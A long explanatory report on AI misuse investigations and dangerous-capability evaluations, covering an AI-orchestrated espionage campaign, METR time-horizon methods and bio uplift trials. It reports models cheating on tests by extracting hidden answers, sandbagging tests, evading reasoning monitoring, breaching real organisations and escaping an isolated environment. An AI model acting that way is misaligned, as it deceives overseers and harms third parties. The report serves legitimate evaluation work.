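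According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. According to a shorter post with the same title, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

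The investigators based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, requests often arrived several times a second, which is good evidence that software was sending them but doesn't establish an exact share of the work. The share also depends on what counts as work, and including people's effort to develop the system that directed Claude would lower the model's share. Anthropic corrected the shorter post the day after publication because it had given the peak as thousands of requests per second.

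Claude's unreliability limited the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What security researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that defenders use to check whether an attacker has been in their systems. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers had used, according to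 Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

There was also disagreement about what AI agents could do. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises some researchers' view that the agents of the time couldn't carry out such an attack. It adds that a few successes among dozens of targets didn't suggest a dangerous new ability.

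The complaint about missing evidence is justified, since outsiders had no way to check the 80 to 90% figure. The low success rate is a weaker objection. An attack can be largely automated and still usually fail, and an attacker who can try many targets with little effort needs only a few successes. The claim that agents couldn't do this kind of work has become much harder to defend since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although that incident doesn't show what Claude did ten months earlier.

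Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes domains, network addresses and malware names for several cases. It also describes Russian espionage through hotel wifi that used a method Microsoft's investigators had written about independently in July.

### What investigators can't see

Investigators can study misuse only after it happens, whereas capability evaluators can test a model before release, on tasks that no attacker has yet tried. But investigations can provide evidence that capability tests can't. As Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology, evaluations can show that a model has an ability but not that anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

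An absence of cases is much harder to learn from. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a case of distillation, involved misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, attackers may have had too little access to the models, or investigators may have missed some cases. Attackers may also have chosen models with weaker protections. One researcher working on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger models.

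Investigators have several blind spots. Some customers use services that don't retain their conversations, which leaves little to investigate. Attackers also use stolen access keys, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties. Attackers may also use different AI models for different parts of an operation, as OpenAI found in February 2026, so each developer sees only the part that involves its own model. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer may see nothing.

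Improvements in detection can also look like changes in attackers' behaviour. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

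Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If investigators had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others, that alone would have produced the whole increase. The researchers also found that more users were asking for help with work inside a network they had already entered. This supports their view that attackers have changed, but detection may have improved most for that kind of work. They also left out banned accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail, so even the starting figure of 33% may not be typical.

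The same caution applies to the totals in published threat reports. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025. That total covers only the networks it caught and chose to report, so it gives little idea of how many there were.

### How findings change tests and safeguards

After the GTG-1002 investigation, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. The case also exposed a weakness in how analysts judge attackers. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but it had used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because its system let Claude carry out one step after another with little human help. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a threat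 modeller who relied on the catalogue alone could miss it. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such behaviour and is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

The clearest example of an investigation leading to a new capability test involves conventional weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic's investigators had found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and Russian freelancers using it to develop a swarm of attack drones. The Yemeni group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team then published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) to accompany the threat report. The team said it focused on drones because investigators had found people misusing models to work on them.

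In one test, each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, and could revise it after each of 12 launches. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, hit it on 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 5%. Across all nine levels of difficulty, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys.

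Anthropic acknowledges that success in a simulation doesn't show that the software would work on a real drone. The company uses the investigators' cases as evidence that the threat is real, and the tests to show how quickly models are improving. It has also introduced classifiers to block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

Investigators found a gap in the threat model behind Anthropic's biological classifier. Two researchers used Claude in projects involving toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but these users were trained scientists in state-supported programmes, working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in this kind of research, and that it can safely offer its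 most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Vetting restrictions broad enough to stop the few worrying projects would probably obstruct many harmless ones.

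## Building and running the tests

After a threat modeller identifies an ability that a severe harm would require, research scientists and evaluation engineers test whether a particular model has it. Scientists mostly decide what to measure and whether a score means what it appears to mean. Engineers build the tests, run them and fix them when they break. Job adverts often combine the two roles.

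Anthropic wanted its threshold-evaluation engineers to build software for running tests at scale and tools that would let biologists and security specialists quickly add their own tests. The engineers also contributed to the capability reports used in release decisions. In an older advert, METR sought people for more scientific work, which involved designing tasks, checking them against human performance and experimenting with different kinds of elicitation.

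METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes a more operational job. This person connects each new model to METR's software, runs it on the tasks, checks the results and writes them up for system cards, regulators and the public. They need to read closely enough to spot bugs in transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did during a run. METR (2026) has also advertised for an infrastructure engineer to look after many thousands of containers running at once. A container is an isolated software environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside it.

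METR's time-horizon evaluation is a good example to follow from start to finish because METR has published so much about it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

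### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster. Each task has written instructions and a scorer, a program that checks whether the answer is good enough.

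Many tasks have a natural pass or fail. Others produce a score on a sliding scale, so the scientist has to choose a cut-off. A model that falls just short of the cut-off gets the same result as one that achieves nothing. For most of the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the target they had given the human testers. For a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, they used the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

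The human testers were professionals in software, machine learning or cyber security, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.

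Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who finish are probably quicker than those who give up. But the testers also came to each task without any background, which can have the opposite effect. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A four-hour task is therefore best thought of as one that takes a capable newcomer four hours.

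Many tasks have no usable human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on expert estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the expanded set. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most when testing the strongest models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more. In a later analysis, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a task listed at 12 hours, that range runs from 3 to 48 hours.

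### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer

The evaluator then connects the model to a harness and tries to get the best performance from it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first use a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a larger, separate set of test tasks. If they tuned the harness on the test tasks, the score would overstate how well the model could handle new ones.

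A model has the ability to do a task if it completes it without cheating, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, lost track of its earlier work, used a broken tool or refused to try. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring, so these problems make the model look safer than it is. After release, other people will have much longer than the testers had to build a harness, and they may build a better one.

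OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber evaluation in which UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important details in view. OpenAI regards avoidable weak elicitation as a measurement failure, and says that if performance is still rising when a test ends, the report should present the score as a lower bound.

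OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in only 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked would pay about $1,000 on average for one success. Whether that cost is reassuring depends on the attacker in the threat model.

The best harness for one model may not be the best for another, which makes comparisons difficult. METR uses a small number of standard harnesses, and even switching between those can affect results. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, GPT-4o's estimated horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Those differences were well within the margin of error, but a closer comparison found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did score higher on the old software.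 A standard harness is sensible for comparing models, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should use the strongest harness they can build for the model in question.

### Checkpoints and repeated runs

Evaluators also have to decide which checkpoint, or saved version, of the model to test. Testing an early one gives the developer more time to prepare safeguards, but it can't replace a test of the model the developer plans to release. Anthropic has advertised for engineers who would show evaluation results on live dashboards during training and automatically detect declines in performance or safety.

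A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing and people have to check the results.

It takes a surprisingly large number of failures to show that a model can't do something. If a model's true chance of success on each run is p, and the runs are independent, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

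p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 runs and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 9.5%. With only six runs and no successes, the bound is 39%, and it takes about 300 runs without a success to bring it down to 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation when there are many runs.

A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 74% chance of failing all 30 runs, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts with it would probably succeed at least once.

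Repeated runs of the same task are also less informative than they seem. METR looked at how GPT-5 performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator runs five tasks six times each and the model fails all 30 runs. If the model either always or never succeeds at any given task, the evaluator has only five independent results. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can do is then about 45%, rather than the 10% that 30 independent runs would give. Adding tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones.

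### Reading transcripts

Evaluators read transcripts to find out why a run succeeded or failed. They look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without showing the ability the test is supposed to measure. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores. Excluding reward hacking lowered METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI.

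Failures deserve the same attention. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its 31 runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. o1 did so in only 2 of 32 runs, but it gave up too early in 16. An evaluator who sees a model giving up early should try a different prompt or harness before concluding that the model can't do the task.

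Sometimes the test itself is flawed. After publishing results using its original set of 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and changed another 53, together two-fifths of the set. It generally did so because the instructions were confusing, the scorer made mistakes or the task was easy to cheat on.

### Calculating a time horizon

Once the scores are final, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. This is a logistic model, in which the chance of success falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

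p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 0.77.

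Finding the 80% horizon means working backwards. At an 80% success rate the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 4 hours 2.31 times gives about 48 minutes. The general formula for the task length at any success rate p is:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/b)

METR writes the same model with natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.6 per doubling into a β of about 0.87.

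| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

This model would still complete almost a quarter of 16-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be only about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

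The choice of curve also affects the estimated time horizon. As an experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve drops below 50% at a longer task length.

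Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data, they found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better on held-out tasks. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

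### How uncertain the horizon is

METR calculates its margin of error with a bootstrap, which shows how much the result would change with a different selection of tasks and runs. METR randomly resamples its groups of related tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the runs of each task, and recalculates the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

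Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. A model may have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

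The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times. METR estimates that correcting for these might reduce the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but it considers anything from 0% to 60% possible.

These tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing. Employees sometimes give a model vague or impossible tasks, which Naam tried to adjust for at OpenAI, and experts who know the work well finish it much faster than METR's testers would. This difference in speed could account for a good part of the gap, since METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than the maintainers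 of its code. Still, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of anyone's four-hour jobs.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had carried out under a nondisclosure agreement. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

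METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
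|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The other estimates also depended on METR having caught the cheating, and the wording of the instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. METR therefore didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

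METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR's own test of this ability contributed little to it. The cheating is also evidence for cyber evaluators, because a model that finds weaknesses in an evaluator's software may be good at finding them elsewhere.

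METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious and that OpenAI had reported other misbehaviour found by its internal monitoring. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it, in effect, that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive to do badly.

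The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't sandbagging in that test. The 52% is a reason to be cautious about applying the result elsewhere, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested might behave differently when it doesn't suspect this. The comparison also depends on the model writing down its suspicions. METR and Apollo have had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5 in 2025, but they can't detect a suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

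Models are getting harder to test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi takes this to mean that later models in the series will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't establish that, or even how often the current model knows.

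When a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines capability evaluations less than propensity evaluations. If it recognises a hacking test and still tries its best, its score is a fair measure of its ability. But an evaluator testing whether a model will misbehave learns very little about its behaviour in real use if the model recognises the test and then behaves well.

### Tests that models have outgrown

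A test can also stop working because models have become too good at it. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. METR's original task set left plenty of room above that, with 14 tasks of eight hours or more. By January 2026 METR had raised that number to 31, but the following month METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it. In May it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

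UK AISI had even less time to use one of its cyber tests. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, but they don't show how much harder a test the model could have passed.

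Longer tasks are expensive to build and calibrate. If half of the human attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks, timing three successful attempts at a 40-hour task requires about six people and up to 240 hours of paid work. Newer models may be released before the test is ready.

METR released a new set of evaluations in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

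Open-ended tasks are harder for AI models to master and closer to real research, where success is often a matter of judgement. But a person has to do much of the scoring, so evaluators can't run them thousands of times overnight, and two experts may disagree about the same answer. An evaluation team will probably need automatic tests to track progress quickly and a smaller number of open-ended ones to check whether that progress extends to work that a program can't score.

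### Keeping the model inside the test

Evaluators sometimes instruct a model to attack a computer system, so they have to make sure the model can reach only the system they built for the purpose. At METR, the infrastructure engineer's duties include adjusting the network to enforce security restrictions. Evaluators can't disconnect everything from the internet, because some tests need a connection. For example, one of METR's shortest tasks requires the model to find facts on Wikipedia.

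On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also had cases in 2026 in which misconfigured tests let models reach real organisations, and both involved the security company Irregular.

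These cases differ from the one in July in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. A misconfigured test is mainly a mistake by the people who set it up, and it is weak evidence that a model could defeat a working barrier. It can still provide evidence about a model's tendencies, because investigators can check the transcript to see whether the model came across signs that its target was real and carried on regardless.

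Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This was sensible, but a developer that stops testing knows less about its next model's hacking abilities.

Engineers can prevent some of these mistakes by checking the boundary themselves before they connect a model. They can block all outside connections by default, allow only those a task needs, and use a separate system to monitor the network and stop the run if anything unexpected happens. When a contractor builds the test and a developer supplies the model, each may assume the other has done these checks, so the two should agree in writing who is responsible for them.

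## Specialists in biology and cyber security

An evaluation engineer can build a reliable test and still be unable to judge the model's answers. Joe Torres helped run a 2025 trial in which beginners used AI models in a biology laboratory. The models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", he said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An engineer with no training in biology would probably accept many of those answers. The same engineer might also be alarmed by fluent textbook material that would help nobody.

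Companies employ biologists, chemists and security researchers to decide which answers would really help an attacker. These specialists also write and grade tasks, question models by hand and run trials with people.

### What the specialists do

Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, a job advert from 2025, describes a biologist who reviews research to decide what level of ability should cause concern, writes a detailed threat model and designs tests for its bottlenecks. The biologist might also discuss a threat model with a national security expert, or train a model further to see whether it becomes superhuman on one of the tests.

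Anthropic wanted people for its Safeguards organisation who had worked with dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, or on stopping the spread of chemical weapons. Part of their job is to build classifiers that distinguish legitimate research from weapons development. The two can involve the same techniques, and only a specialist may notice the detail that separates them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the company's evaluation data.

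Developers publish much less about chemical and nuclear work than about biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about twelve pages on biology, but less than a page each on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks.

The cyber specialist in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role designs experiments to test what models can do on their own in realistic attacks. Sample projects include pitting AI attackers against AI defenders on a network and having models work on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software. The specialist also compares the models with human experts and builds tools that find and patch vulnerabilities.

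Some problems need more than one kind of specialist. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. A conventional security tester might have stopped there, but the team got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

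Outside organisations supply expertise that a developer may lack. SecureBio writes question sets in biology and has its own scientists test models before release. RAND also does some testing, and in December 2025 two of its scientists showed that commercially available models could help with a difficult stage of laboratory work on a virus. RAND studies the defences around the models too. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it argues that no single safeguard is enough, and that governments also need to screen purchases of ingredients, detect misuse and deter attackers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a cyber evaluation by Irregular among the outside checks on Beam, the company's first open-weight model.

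### Question sets and expert probing in biology

Biologists usually start with question sets because they are quick to run and easy to repeat. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes several. ProtocolQA has 82 questions, each about a published laboratory procedure with a deliberate mistake added, and the model has to work out how to correct it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, covers practical laboratory troubleshooting. A companion test covers practical knowledge of the human pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts.

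The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. SecureBio gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts, who scored 22% on average. Anthropic notes that the questions were within these scientists' own specialities, and that Claude went from below their level to comfortably above it within a year. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week to test two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. The model beat every expert score on SecureBio's question sets. Its results on longer agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive.

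Scores like these have made question sets much less useful for ruling out danger. When models scored below experts, a developer could reasonably argue that a model was unlikely to replace one. Models now score above experts, so developers need to know whether a person could use the models' answers.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help novices with computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were either failing to draw out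 the models' best answers or ignoring good advice.

Specialists can learn more by questioning a model directly, because they can follow up a vague answer and notice when a confident one is wrong. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human input.

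Developers rely heavily on specialists' judgement when the threat is a new type of weapon, since nobody can responsibly build one to check a model's advice. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that most of the case rested on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

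A specialist's assessment of a model's answers is relevant evidence, but it is hard for anyone else to reproduce, because another expert might have asked better questions or graded the answers more generously. This method will also become less reliable as models improve, because a specialist may not recognise a good idea that is beyond their own knowledge.

Trials with people are the most direct test of uplift. In many of them, participants only produce a written plan, as in the trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 and Deloitte graded. Anthropic has since reported two trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one testing help with a virology protocol and the other testing help with a catastrophic biological scenario. The few earlier studies in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer.

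### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

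The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All 153 participants had a four-hour introduction to using AI before they knew which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but gave them no instructions. Participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

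The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. The table compares the result with the figures the researchers used to plan the trial and with the average forecast from a separate survey of specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

| Completed the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
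| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The groups' results on the main measure differed by one person, so the trial found no significant effect there. The AI models did seem to help with some of the work. About 69% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

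The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI models would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but under the statistical model the probability of some improvement was about 85%.

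### What so few completions can show

This trial's null result is weak evidence that the effect of AI models is small. The trial had many participants but only nine completions, and the precision of the estimate depends more on completions. The completion rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the rate to about a quarter, or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

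Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI models doubled the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, the researchers would have needed 250 to 300 people in each group. They could also have given people more time or set easier tasks.

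The trial is much more informative about the absolute rate. Four of the 77 beginners using mid-2025 models succeeded, so the true completion rate for people like them was probably below 13%. That is well short of the 27% forecasters expected, and it rules out the possibility that those models could have taken most beginners through the core tasks in eight weeks.

The estimate of 1.4 is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues carried out that analysis after they knew how few people had finished. It is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a measurement. Multiplying 1.4 across the three core tasks would also be a mistake, because people's chances on different tasks are not independent and the models' help varied from task to task. In the same statistical model, the estimated improvement across the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to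 2.35.

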